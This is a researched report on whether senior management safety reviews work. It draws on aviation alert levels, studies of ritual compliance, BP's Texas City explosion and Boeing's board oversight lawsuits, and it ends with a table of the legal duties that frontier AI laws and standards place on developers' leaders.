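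The Tanzania Civil Aviation Authority warns of "practical drift", in which daily work gradually departs from what its designers intended, and recommends indicators and alerts to help control it. But alert levels that reset every year can drift along with the work. The airline could guard against this by keeping a fixed line at 14 alongside them, or by showing the board five years of data on one chart.

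Erratic rates in the past also raise the lines, as ICAO acknowledges. If last year's standard deviation had been 4 instead of 2, the first line would have been at 16 and the airline would have had no alert in March. The order of the months doesn't affect the calculation. If last year's rates had come in the order listed above, climbing from 9 in January to 15 in December, the mean, the standard deviation and the lines would be the same. The board should therefore look at the chart as well as the alerts.

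Alert levels mean less when they are calculated from few data points. ICAO's short guide *Alert levels calculation* uses four yearly rates of 3.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 2.5. Their mean is 3 and their standard deviation is 0.5, so the +1 SD line is at 3.5, a rate that two of the four years had already reached. When counts are small, a single incident can also make a large difference. In the sample data in ICAO's 2013 manual, an airline has two reportable incidents in March, which put it just above its +2 SD line but do not trigger an alert. A third incident that month would have taken it past the +3 SD line.

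The method is nearly useless for catastrophic accidents. An airline that averaged one accident every two years would have a terrible record, but it would still have no accidents in about 60% of years. ICAO warns that relying on accident figures can create false confidence in an organisation that is close to disaster. Dai Whittingham of the UK Flight Safety Committee illustrated this mistake to Pierobon with a story from his childhood in North Wales. His father spread flour around their garden, calling it a "special powder" that would keep elephants away, and no elephants came.

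Rare events need other measures. TAP's maintenance arm counted in-flight engine shutdowns, with a target of at most one a year. It rated none as green, one as yellow and two or more as red. An airline can also track precursors, as the fictional airline does, but this helps only if the precursor really leads to the accident and someone has thought to measure it. ICAO says that alert levels suit purely technical systems, such as engines, better than systems in which people play a large part, because human performance is harder to measure reliably. The board therefore also needs evidence beyond charts, such as audits of whether critical controls work and what pilots say when asked.

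## Do management reviews improve safety, or do they become a ritual?

Critics of management systems believe that real organisations often hold reviews like the one in which the fictional board merely "noted" its alert. They rely mostly on theory and interviews, while supporters rely mostly on correlations between management systems and accident rates. None of the studies below separates the effect of the management review from that of the rest of the system, so they show more about how reviews go wrong than about how much a good review improves safety.

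### How a review becomes a ritual

*Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, argues that organisations adopt formal structures partly because regulators, customers and the public see them as signs of good management. A company without a safety committee looks negligent, whether or not the committee would prevent an accident. But such structures often fit badly with daily work, so organisations keep the two apart, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Managers maintain the structure for outsiders, let staff get on with the job, and avoid inspecting the work closely enough to expose the gap. A decoupled management review would be an annual meeting with a full agenda that makes no difference to the people who fly or repair aircraft.

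In *The Audit Society* (1997), a book about the spread of auditing in Britain, the accounting professor Michael Power described how auditors increasingly checked an organisation's systems of control instead of the work itself. This is often the only practical way to check a large organisation, but it can reassure people too easily. An auditor might confirm that an airline reviews its unstable approaches every quarter without learning whether there are fewer of them. Power also warned of the opposite failure, in which auditing reshapes the work. An airline might choose its safety indicators because it has tidy records for them, and then manage whatever those indicators measure.

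In *Safety work versus the safety of work* (2019), Drew Rae and David Provan distinguish the "safety work" of safety departments from the "safety of work". Safety work is what people do in the name of safety, such as holding meetings, writing risk assessments and completing audits. The safety of work is whether the people doing the dangerous job are protected from harm. Safety work can show commitment, satisfy outsiders or meet the company's own rules without changing the job. A management review is safety work, and it affects the safety of work only through its decisions, for example when an executive pays for simulator instructors.

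In an earlier paper on "safety clutter" (2018), Rae, Provan and two colleagues discussed safety procedures and paperwork that pile up without making operations safer. They argued that these are easier to add than to remove, since a manager who abolishes a form may get the blame for the next accident. Management reviews could easily add to the clutter. If every review must record improvements, the simplest one is another checklist, and few reviews are likely to end with a decision to stop doing something.

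Even when leaders take a review seriously, its value depends on what they are told. In a 2003 study, Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees and found that 85% had, at least once, felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. A common reason was fear of being seen as a troublemaker. The sample was small, and the concerns covered far more than safety, but the same pressure exists at every level of an airline. As managers pass a report upward, "five training actions have stopped because we have no instructors" might become "training is progressing, with some resource constraints", which is not a lie but gives the chief executive no reason to act.

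### Interviews in certified companies

The most direct evidence of ritual comes from ISO-certified companies. For *ISO 9000: Outside the Iron Cage* (2003), Olivier Boiral interviewed managers and employees of certified organisations. Some were enthusiastic about the quality system, some openly rejected it, and others went along with it ceremonially, keeping the documents in order for auditors while doubting that the documents had much to do with their work.

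Boiral's *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (2007) examined nine Canadian organisations certified to ISO 14001, the environmental standard. It again found a gap between the documented system and daily practice, and some of the activity was intended mainly to show auditors that the organisation conformed. For a third study, *ISO Certificates as Organizational Degrees?* (2012), Boiral interviewed people involved in certification, including auditors and consultants, and compared the certificate to an academic degree. Some companies prepared for the audit like students cramming for an exam, putting their records in order shortly before the auditor arrived.

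These studies show that ceremonial compliance exists and describe how the people involved explain it. They cover only a handful of the many thousands of certified organisations, so they can't show how common it is, and they didn't measure whether the ceremonial companies had worse results. They also concern quality and environmental systems rather than safety systems. Airline managers may take a safety review more seriously because an accident could kill their passengers and colleagues. But aviation inspectors check the same kind of evidence as certification auditors, such as agendas, minutes and lists of actions, which are easy to prepare in advance.

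### Texas City and the wrong indicator

Leaders can also fail while paying close attention. On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a distillation tower while restarting it. Flammable liquid escaped through a vent stack, and the vapour exploded. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180, according to *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB).

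At the CSB's urging, BP set up and paid for an independent panel of 11 people under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The panel examined the safety culture, safety management systems and corporate oversight of BP's five US refineries. Its main conclusion, as CBS News reported, was that BP had emphasised personal safety and neglected process safety. Personal safety means preventing injuries to individual workers, such as falls and burns, while process safety means preventing the leaks, fires and explosions that can kill many people at once.

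BP had greatly reduced its personal injury rates and, in the panel's view, mistook this for evidence that process safety was acceptable. Better gloves and handrails reduce injuries, but they don't make a tower less likely to overflow. An airline would make the same mistake if it judged flight safety by the rate of back injuries among its baggage handlers.

The injury rate had an obvious appeal to senior managers. Minor injuries are common enough to chart every month, and managers can bring the rate down within a year or two. A chart of major explosions would have been just as misleading, because it would have stayed at zero for years. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) warned that a long period without a process accident can itself breed complacency, as "people can forget to be afraid" and workers come to rely on how things were done before.

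BP's failure differed from the one Meyer and Rowan described. Its leaders tracked injury rates, set out to improve them and succeeded. Their reviews could have satisfied most of ISO's agenda, which requires managers to look at trends in measurements but lets the company choose the measurements. They would have found it harder to use injury rates to answer the FAA's question of whether each risk control works, but only if someone had first listed the controls against explosions.

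BP had information about process safety, but Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the CSB, said that the company's executives and board had either not received process safety audits and risk information or had not responded to them (Claims Journal, 2007). BP needed better reporting lines if the audits never reached the top, but more reports would not have helped if leaders received the audits and did not act.

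The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, also relied on injury rates, and concentrated its inspections on sites where they were high. The refinery had fatal accidents over two decades, but OSHA carried out only one planned process safety inspection there, in 1998, according to a CSB investigator in the Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*. An independent check adds little if it relies on the same misleading number as the company.

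The panel found no evidence that BP had deliberately skimped on safety to cut costs, but the CSB disputed this, according to CNNMoney's *Safety panel slams BP over refinery blast* (2007). If the CSB was right, choosing a better indicator would have solved only part of the problem, because executives would also have had to question their own budgets.

Both investigations recommended changes to how BP's leaders oversaw safety. The panel recommended that BP's board monitor safety at the refineries and engage an independent monitor for at least five years to report annually to the board on progress with the panel's recommendations. It also recommended that the board report publicly each year, according to Chemical Processing's *Panel blasts BP's safety practices*. The CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels* called for an additional director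 with expertise in process safety and for executives to use new safety indicators.

Texas City is a single accident, and investigators knew the outcome when they studied it. The panel was not asked to find the root causes, so its report cannot prove that a better management review would have prevented the explosion. But the panel found "material deficiencies" in safety at all five refineries, which makes it less likely that its conclusions were just hindsight about one disaster.

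### Do safety management systems reduce accidents?

The best-known attempt to answer this question for transport is *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems* (Thomas, 2012), published by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB). The review searched seven databases for peer-reviewed studies that had measured safety outcomes. Of 2,009 articles, 37 met the criteria. Only 14 of the 37 concerned systems meant to prevent rare catastrophes, and the other 23 concerned ordinary workplace injuries. Three of the 37 were about aviation, two about shipping and none about rail.

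The 37 studies were mostly weak. One was an earlier systematic review, one was a randomised trial, and the other 35 were mainly comparisons between organisations or surveys at one point in time. The trial showed that researchers can test a safety programme rigorously, but it did not measure whether the programme made anyone safer.

Thomas divided the studies by the kind of outcome they measured. Nineteen used objective measures, such as accident rates or observed behaviour, and 15 of those dealt with workplace injuries. Most of the 15 found a benefit from some part of the management system. Two of them, in manufacturing and chemicals, found significantly lower accident rates at companies with certified systems. These are correlations, and a careful company may be more likely both to seek certification and to avoid accidents, in which case its existing habits would explain the lower accident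 rate.

Only four studies with objective measures concerned catastrophic accidents, and their results were mixed. In the UK offshore oil and gas industry, management commitment and health programmes were associated with lower accident rates. But a European study found that scores on a standard audit of safety management did not predict injuries or leaks. A US study by Elliott and colleagues (2008) found no real relationship between everyday safety performance and catastrophic events, though BP had assumed one at its refineries. Isadore Rosenthal, who co-wrote the US study, had also sat on the Baker Panel.

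The other 18 studies relied on people's own reports of safety. They commonly found that management commitment and communication about safety mattered. This offers only limited support for reviews by senior leaders, because a worker who likes the company may give high marks to both managers and safety when the same questionnaire asks about both. Thomas also pointed out that such surveys cannot show which causes which.

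None of this isolates the effect of the management review. Studies that tried to separate the parts of an SMS had different findings about which ones matter. In Thai construction, incident investigation, audits, control of subcontractors and safety incentives were associated with fewer accidents. In US manufacturing, the important parts were finding hazards, tracking efforts to control them, and health promotion. A Dutch study found more success where interventions got shop-floor staff and line managers talking, motivated the managers, and strengthened the system's monitoring and learning. Tracking and learning are part of what a management review is for, but a company can do both without one. Isolating the review's effect would be hard because an SMS has so many parts. Australian rail rules list 29, and "Review of the SMS" is only one of them.

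Thomas suspected that effectiveness might depend on the effort a company puts into the whole system rather than on any particular part. This is plausible but difficult to test. He quotes a 2006 review that found accidents had fallen less than expected after companies adopted such systems. Most practitioners still believed in the idea and concluded that the companies had not adopted "effective" systems. If people call a system effective only when accidents fall, no result could count against the idea that effective systems reduce accidents.

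The report also makes a stronger claim in its summary than in its discussion. The summary says that an SMS does appear to reduce accidents in high-risk industries, while the discussion says that even the latest research cannot adequately answer the question. The discussion fits the 37 studies better. Darby (2013), in *SMS Under the Microscope*, an article for the Flight Safety Foundation, asked whether the concept had been "oversold". That would be fair to say of some regulators' claims, but a lack of good studies is not evidence that the systems fail. Thomas excluded qualitative research, so interview studies like Boiral's could not have counted as evidence against the systems either.

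Better studies are hard to do because airline accidents are rare. Suppose airlines have one serious accident per million flights, and good management reviews cut that rate by 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, a researcher would need about 150 million flights by airlines with good reviews and another 150 million by airlines without them. At around 40 million flights a year worldwide, that is more than seven years of all airline traffic, even if the two groups of airlines were otherwise identical.

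Workplace injuries are common enough to study statistically. Kala Viswanathan, Matthew Johnson and Michael Toffel (2024) compared US workplaces certified to OHSAS 18001, a former occupational safety standard that required management reviews, with similar uncertified ones. Safer workplaces were more likely to become certified, which confirms the worry that simple comparisons overstate the benefit of certification. But certification was also followed by about 20% fewer injuries and illnesses. This is stronger evidence than most of the studies Thomas found, and it suggests that certified systems are not just a ritual. However, the study tested the whole certified system, not management review alone, and fewer injuries may not mean a lower risk of catastrophe, as Texas City showed.

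In October 2025, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) listed a new study of airlines and other air transport operators, *Safety study into the limitations in the application of safety management systems* (2025). The bureau notes that many people credit these systems with improving safety, but several of its recent investigations had found significant problems in how operators implemented and used them. The study is meant to document common deficiencies, so it may show where management reviews fail, but it is unlikely to show how many accidents they prevent.

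### Evidence from hospital boards

Senior leaders can be studied more closely in hospitals, because there are thousands of hospitals and they have measured the quality of care for years. For *Hospital Governance and the Quality of Care* (2010), Ashish Jha and Arnold Epstein surveyed the chairs of US non-profit hospital boards, and 722 replied. Fewer than half named quality of care as one of their board's top two priorities. Boards of hospitals that scored well on standard measures of care were more likely to give quality a high priority and to review data on it.

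None of the board chairs at low-scoring hospitals thought their hospital was worse than the typical US hospital, and 58% thought it was better. A board that believes this could review quality at every meeting and still see no need to change anything. It would need comparisons with other hospitals, or someone willing to say the results were poor.

In *Hospital Board and Management Practices Are Strongly Related to Hospital Performance* (2015), Thomas Tsai, Jha and colleagues used surveys of hospitals in the United States and England to study boards, front-line managers and quality of care together. Hospitals with better management practices provided better care, and hospitals with higher-rated boards had better management. Where boards paid more attention to clinical quality, managers also monitored it better. This suggests that a board's attention to quality could plausibly affect patient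 care through the questions managers learn to expect.

Both studies are correlational. Good boards may improve hospitals, but well-run hospitals may also attract good directors, and hospitals with more money can afford both better care and better data. Hospital boards also carry out oversight rather than management review. Even so, these studies are the closest evidence here to a test of what senior people do, because they measured it separately.

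### How regulators look for ritual

Aviation regulators know about the problem and have built a tool to detect it. The Safety Management International Collaboration Group (SM ICG) brings together regulators including the FAA and EASA. SM ICG's *Safety Management System (SMS) Evaluation Tool* (2019) rates each part of an SMS on four levels: present, suitable, operating and effective. EASA's *Management System Assessment Tool* (2023) uses the same scale. Applied to a company's highest safety committee, it works roughly like this:

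| Level | General meaning | For the senior safety committee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Present | The company has documented it | The company has set up a committee |
| Suitable | It fits the company's size, complexity and risks | The accountable executive and department heads attend; the committee meets often enough and covers both risks and compliance |
| Operating | People use it and it produces something | Records show who attended, what they discussed and what actions they set; members check resources and follow up actions |
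| Effective | It achieves its purpose and improves safety | Members agree on actions, and staff complete them on time; the committee acts on safety performance and tells the company what it decided |

When a company first applies for approval, inspectors mostly expect its processes to be present and suitable, which they can largely check from documents. Later they expect the processes to be operating and, eventually, effective. Most ritual reviews are operating but not effective. A review counts as operating if managers meet on schedule, fill in the minutes and close minor actions, even if it has never affected a flight.

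Both tools list signs that a senior review is more than paperwork. Inspectors should look for participants who challenge what they hear when the evidence is thin, and for senior managers who know the company's most significant risks. EASA adds that records should show the evidence behind the safety review board's decisions. Elsewhere in the tools, inspectors look for:

- an accountable executive who can provide enough resources, and evidence that the company has stopped activities when the risk was unacceptable
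- indicators that measure what is important rather than what is easy to measure
- action when an indicator gets worse
- repeat audit findings, overdue actions, and differences between the company's own audits and outside ones
- senior managers who actively ask about audits instead of waiting for the results

The second item might have helped at Texas City. An inspector who asked how the injury rate related to the risk of an explosion would have found the gap without special knowledge of refineries. The last item is a good test of whether reviews have become a ritual because it concerns what leaders do between meetings, when no one is taking minutes.

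The tools rely heavily on the inspector's judgement. SM ICG acknowledges that these judgements may be subjective. It recommends training and suggests using teams of inspectors. EASA says the assessment must not become a box-ticking exercise, and that "being compliant" does not necessarily mean "being safe". In separate guidance, SM ICG noted that little practical information was available on overseeing an SMS that a company already has in place.

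### Can companies game the scale?

Ritual reviews can earn ratings at least up to "operating", because the evaluation tools are public and a company can read in advance what inspectors will look for and prepare the records. SM ICG also says that inspectors cannot rate anything as present unless the company has documented it. This rule is sensible because a practice that exists only in one manager's head may disappear when that manager leaves. But a small company with excellent informal reviews gets no credit until it writes them down, while a larger one can start with the paperwork and add the substance later or not at all.

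Once a company's SMS is in place, inspectors should issue a formal finding, which the company has to correct, if a process is not operating. If the process is operating but not effective, SM ICG says they should not issue a finding and may only suggest improvements. A ceremonial review can therefore continue for years without breaking a rule. EASA's 2023 edition partly closes this gap by allowing a finding if the company repeatedly ignores signs that its system is ineffective or does nothing to improve it.

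The reason for this leniency is that if inspectors punished every process that had not yet worked, companies would have a motive to hide their failures, and the review would lose the honest reports it depends on. SM ICG advises against turning the ratings into scores because scores may encourage the wrong behaviour. For regulators who score anyway, both tools recommend giving much more credit for "effective" than for the lower levels.

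European companies can also benefit from good ratings, because an authority may inspect them on a longer cycle. Before extending the cycle, the authority should ensure that all processes are operating and that four of them are effective: hazard identification, risk assessment and mitigation, management of change, and compliance monitoring. EASA does not include the senior managers' review of the SMS among the four. An airline that met the other conditions, such as having no findings of the most serious kind, could therefore qualify for less frequent inspection with a review that is operating but not effective. This seems like an oversight, because longer gaps between inspections leave the airline more dependent on its own review.

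An "Effective" rating is harder to fake but also harder to prove, because it requires evidence of a positive safety impact, which hardly exists for rare accidents. An inspector has to rely on intermediate signs, such as completed actions and improving indicators. Those signs can mislead, as BP's improving injury rates did. A high rating also does not guarantee future safety. EASA warns that conditions change and that old risk assessments may no longer hold, and the European audit scores in Thomas's review could not predict leaks.

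Inspectors have the best chance of recognizing a ritual review when they choose the evidence themselves. SM ICG suggests checking how the company dealt with one hazard it had identified, and EASA suggests following one significant risk through the whole system. At the airline with the unstable approaches, an inspector could pick the problem airport and separately ask the chief executive, the head of training and a few pilots what had changed there since the last review. The airline could rehearse an answer about its review process, but it would struggle much more to prepare everyone for a question about one airport.

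## What do the Boeing cases show about safety oversight at the top of a company?

Shareholders have sued Boeing's directors twice for failing to oversee safety, first after two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019, and again after a panel blew out of an airliner in flight in 2024. In between, the board added a safety committee and began receiving regular safety reports. Both lawsuits drew on internal company documents, so outsiders can see in unusual detail what managers told the directors and what they left out.

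### Two crashes and no safety committee

In October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, and in March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa. The crashes killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software acted on false readings from a sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

Shareholders sued Boeing's directors in the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears disputes about how companies registered in that state are run. They sued on Boeing's behalf, so any money recovered would go to the company. Directors normally decide whether a company sues, so the shareholders first had to persuade the court that most of the directors could not decide impartially because they were likely to be liable themselves. At that stage no one testifies, and the judge takes the specific facts in the complaint as true and draws reasonable inferences in the shareholders'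 favour.

In September 2021, the judge, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn, let most of the case proceed. According to The D&O Diary (2021), a blog about directors' liability, the shareholders had sufficiently alleged that the board had no means of overseeing safety before the first crash and ignored warnings between the first and the second.

The first failure was that the board had no committee directly responsible for aircraft safety, no regular agenda item on safety, and no routine that required managers to report to it on safety. Directors therefore heard about safety when managers chose to raise it. According to the complaint, managers had seen warning signs that never reached the board.

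The judge accepted these allegations for the purpose of an early ruling. Boeing settled before any trial, so no court decided whether they were true. Zurn (2026) summarised the terms in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, the ruling in the second lawsuit. Boeing received $237.5 million and agreed to board reforms, which required at least three directors to have knowledge of aviation, engineering or product safety oversight and barred the chief executive from chairing the board.

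### What Delaware law asks of directors

The legal test comes from a 1996 Delaware case about a health-care company called Caremark. Directors fail it if they "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls", or if they had such a system but consciously failed to monitor it, for example by ignoring its warnings. Both failures require bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job, so even gross negligence is not enough.

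The Delaware Supreme Court applied the first part of the test in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), after contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people. The defendants argued that the board did not itself need to monitor food safety, because the company was subject to extensive regulation and regular government inspections. The court disagreed (Jones Day, *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects*, 2019). A company can comply with regulations even if its directors have no system for learning whether its food is safe.

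This reasoning matters for an aircraft maker because the FAA has to certify its designs, and Boeing's directors could not substitute the FAA's approval for their own monitoring. But the test is mostly whether directors made an honest effort, so directors who read the reports and then respond badly will usually pass.

### The Aerospace Safety Committee

The board created its Aerospace Safety Committee in 2019, after the second crash, and the settlement later listed it among the reforms. The committee oversees the safety of Boeing's aerospace products, from design and manufacture through operation and maintenance. According to Zurn, its members were all independent directors with extensive experience in fields such as engineering, aviation or safety.

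The committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, or about once every six weeks, although this includes emergency meetings after the 2024 accident. It received four kinds of report:

| Report | What it covered |
| --- | --- |
| Risk register | Measurements of known safety and quality risks, such as poor records or debris left inside aircraft, and progress in reducing them |
| In-service safety | Recent incidents involving Boeing aircraft, the company's response and its view of the causes |
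| SMS implementation | Progress with the SMS, including Speak Up, the company's confidential reporting system |
| Special attention | Other matters that needed the committee's attention, such as the amount of rework (repairs to earlier defects) |

Managers were supposed to tell the directors about a significant incident within 24 hours, or as soon as reasonably practicable. The full board also discussed aircraft safety at every meeting, and twice a year it heard from the Chief Aerospace Safety Officer, a post Boeing created in 2021.

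Boeing had formally closed all three gaps from the first lawsuit: it had a committee, a regular agenda item and a routine for reporting upward. But this was board oversight rather than management review, so the directors still depended on what Boeing's executives brought them.

### What the directors heard in 2022 and 2023

Managers gave the directors a lot of bad news. They said that Boeing had lost experienced workers during the pandemic and faced the "Toughest Recruiting Environment in Decades". They reported defects in parts from Spirit AeroSystems, the supplier that built about 70% of each 737 MAX. In June 2023 they told the committee that rework had increased since 2022.

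Some of this information affected decisions. In a December 2022 presentation, managers rated staffing, quality, the supply chain and the health of the factory as yellow or red risks to their plan to build more 737 MAXs. The presentation also delayed the target of 38 aircraft a month from the end of 2022 to the middle of 2023. In October 2023, the board authorised Boeing to put $100 million into Spirit, which was short of money.

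Other problems persisted, including some workers improperly "stamping" steps in building an aircraft. A stamp certifies that the worker completed the step correctly. Boeing's compliance report for 2022 described extensive work on the causes, new mandatory training, simpler instructions and better tools for tracking the work. A year later, managers reported that the problem had been "steady" since 2021 and that their efforts had not yet produced meaningful improvement. They now thought confusion among employees was a considerable part of the cause, so they increased communication and training.

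Many boards are never told so plainly that a remedy has not worked. In a good management review, the directors would have asked why more training would succeed when the first round had not, and set a deadline for the figures to improve. Zurn's ruling does not describe them setting a deadline, but they may have done so. The judge was deciding whether they had acted in bad faith and did not need to recount every discussion.

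Another weakness concerned removals, in which Boeing's workers take a part off an unfinished aircraft and put it back or replace it. The FAA requires a record of this work. Since 2019, the FAA had taken numerous formal or informal actions over Boeing's policy on removals, according to a plea agreement that Boeing and the US Department of Justice filed in 2024. The compliance reports for 2022 and 2023 mentioned that Boeing had received letters of investigation and other notices from the FAA, but the shareholders could not show that the directors knew what these were about. A director who hears only that the FAA has sent several notices, even if that is accurate, cannot tell whether they concern unrelated slips or the same weakness each time.

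### Four missing bolts

On 5 January 2024, an Alaska Airlines 737-9 was climbing out of Portland, Oregon, when its left door plug blew off at about 15,000 feet. A door plug is a panel that fills the opening for an emergency exit the airline doesn't need. The pilots landed safely back in Portland. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries, and the other 169 people on board were unhurt, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025).

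The fuselage had arrived from Spirit with defective rivets. To repair them, workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had to remove the four bolts securing the plug and open it. They replaced the rivets and closed the plug, but nobody put the bolts back.

According to the NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025), Boeing's procedures reserved door plug work for certain technicians, none of whom was working when the plug was closed. Nobody properly recorded the work either, so no quality inspection followed.

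Directors would struggle to spot this kind of failure from reports, because a removal that nobody records never enters a count of defects. Auditors would have to compare the aircraft with the paperwork to find it. For example, they could pick a few aircraft on the production line, ask workers what they had removed that week, and check whether each removal had a record. A committee can ask for such an audit, but only if someone has told it that removals are a weak point.

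The NTSB found that the probable cause of the Alaska Airlines door plug accident was Boeing's failure to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight, according to FLYING's *NTSB Releases Final Report on Alaska Door Plug Failure*. It did not find that Boeing's directors had neglected their duties. AVweb's *NTSB Cites Boeing, FAA Shortcomings In Alaska Door Plug Final Report* reports that the NTSB also cited the FAA's inadequate oversight and audits as contributing factors.

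Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the NTSB, said that the deficiencies "should have been evident" to both Boeing and the FAA, CBS News reported. Such judgements are easier to make after an accident, but the FAA's earlier actions over removals suggest that people in both organisations had at least some of the relevant information beforehand.

### What the expert panel found below the board

In a December 2020 law on aircraft certification, Congress ordered a study of Boeing's safety management. A panel of experts from government, industry and elsewhere began work in March 2023, ten months before the door plug blew off, and published its report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, in February 2024. The panel was asked to examine Boeing's safety culture and SMS rather than any particular accident. It read more than 4,000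 pages of Boeing's documents, analysed seven surveys and held more than 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA staff.

The panel found a "disconnect" between senior managers and the rest of the company on safety culture. Boeing's SMS documents followed the ICAO and FAA frameworks, but many employees could not explain the purpose of the SMS or their role in it. Boeing kept changing the procedures, which added to the confusion. When it revised its main SMS manual between 2022 and 2023, it described the changes only as "Major Rewrite".

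How Boeing collected safety concerns was a more serious problem for the directors. Speak Up was the company's preferred reporting channel, but employees doubted it was anonymous and generally preferred to tell their managers. Managers did not consistently enter those concerns into the SMS, and the panel could not verify that anyone tracked and resolved them systematically. Some managers might also have to investigate reports from their own part of the company while deciding the pay and promotions of the people involved.

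This makes one of the committee's figures hard to interpret. In December 2023, managers told the committee that employees had made fewer Speak Up reports than in 2022. The drop could mean that there were fewer problems, that employees trusted the system less, or that they were taking the same problems to their managers, in which case those problems would not be counted in the committee's figures.

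The panel also found little evidence that Boeing measured whether its reforms worked. More than 1,000 Boeing employees do certification work on the FAA's behalf, such as approving designs and inspecting parts. Boeing had reorganised their unit to protect them from pressure by managers, but when the panel asked for data on the effect, Boeing provided none. Boeing also counted how many people had completed SMS training but did not measure what they had learned.

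In 2020, the FAA accepted the SMS at Boeing's airliner business as meeting the intent of its rules, which were then voluntary for manufacturers. The panel nevertheless concluded that Boeing had concentrated on risk management and, to some extent, safety policy, and had not fully implemented all four components. Safety assurance, which includes management review, was one of the less developed components. Boeing had detailed procedures for using the SMS to assess decisions about its products, but none for identifying business decisions that might affect safety, such as a cut in experienced staff.

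Boeing's executives had only a small direct financial incentive to improve product safety, which accounted for about 4% of their annual bonus award for 2022. Their long-term incentive programme also required them to complete SMS training, which is another measure of attendance.

The panel spoke to only a tiny fraction of Boeing's more than 150,000 employees, and some of those it interviewed said that the company's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. It interviewed only one director, and most of what it wrote about the board came from a public document for shareholders. Its findings are much better evidence about the information reaching the committee than about how well the directors used it.

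Several of the panel's 53 recommendations would strengthen the links between staff and senior leaders. The panel wanted Boeing to record and track concerns that employees raise informally with managers. It also wanted leaders to receive the results of regular safety surveys promptly and follow each corrective action to completion. It recommended that Boeing check that its safety indicators work, and tell the Aerospace Safety Committee what it learns from outsiders and from comparisons with other companies.

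### Boeing's response and the second lawsuit

The Aerospace Safety Committee met within a day of the blowout and twice more in the following week. It considered whether early inspections of other aircraft pointed to wider production problems, and it arranged for some of its members to join an inspection at the factory on 18 January. Over the next few months, Boeing paused work on all its airliner production lines to concentrate on quality. It also agreed to buy Spirit, partly to improve the quality of its aircraft.

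Regulators also put pressure on the company. The FAA temporarily grounded 171 aircraft and, later in January, effectively limited 737 MAX production to 38 a month. In March 2024 it reported 97 alleged breaches of its requirements, including quality control failures at Boeing and Spirit. Boeing's managers took a safety and quality plan to the committee in April, and the company sent the FAA its proposed corrective actions a month later.

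Shareholders sued again, arguing that the board had seen "dozens of red flags" before the accident and that its production targets put profit ahead of safety. Their complaint had 95 pages of allegations about reports to the board and its committees. Zurn dismissed the case in August 2026. The shareholders cannot file the same claims again, according to Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, partners at the law firm that defended the directors.

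Zurn held that the reports showed a board attentive to safety. Many of the supposed red flags were ordinary business risks, such as a shortage of experienced workers, and others had no clear connection to the missing bolts. Managers had told the directors that they were working on the stamping problem, and the reports did not show that the board needed to step in. The judge wrote that these were at most "yellow flags". Production targets were a business decision, and Boeing had delayed them when problems arose.

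The legal test is lenient for a good reason, because directors would have a motive to ask for fewer reports if every unwelcome one could later count against them. But a board could easily pass the test while hearing about the same problem year after year, so winning the case is weak evidence that the oversight worked.

A separate class action over Boeing's statements to investors was still pending when Zurn ruled. From 2027, FAA inspectors will also be able to enforce SMS requirements that Boeing had adopted voluntarily.

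### Was the committee worth having?

Boeing had the committee for more than four years before the door plug blew off. The committee had expert members, met often and received detailed reports. This shows only that a board can have such a committee while important information gets lost lower down, as seems to have happened with removals, or while a known problem continues, as stamping did.

The committee may still have been useful, and the results might have been worse without the reforms. Nobody knows how many defects Boeing fixed because managers expected the directors to ask about them, and accidents that the committee helped to prevent would not appear in a lawsuit. The committee also began work at a bad time. Boeing lost many experienced workers because of the pandemic, which also disrupted Spirit, and either problem could have led to more defects however well the board did its job.

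Boeing's record also can't show how often such committees fail, because people studied it so closely only after its failures became public. Another company might have the same weaknesses and have been luckier. Researchers can't compare hundreds of boards, as they did with hospitals, because only a handful of companies build large airliners, and the FAA's panel examined only Boeing.

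## What do laws and standards require of leaders at AI developers?

None of the main laws on frontier AI requires a developer's chief executive to hold a management review, though the FAA requires an airline's accountable executive to do so. The closest legal duties are for the company to follow its frontier safety framework and check it about once a year. Only ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary standard, requires a management review by that name.

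| Text | Legal force | Regular check | Role of leaders | Possible sanction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Voluntary way to show compliance with the binding AI Act | Framework assessment at least every 12 months | Board oversees; executives manage the risks | Under the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
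| California's SB 53 | Binding since 1 January 2026 | Framework review at least once a year | Company describes its own governance practices | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's | Similar to California's | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| ISO/IEC 42001, clause 9.3 | Voluntary | Management review at planned intervals | Top managers carry out the review | Loss of the certificate |

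### The framework assessment in the EU Code

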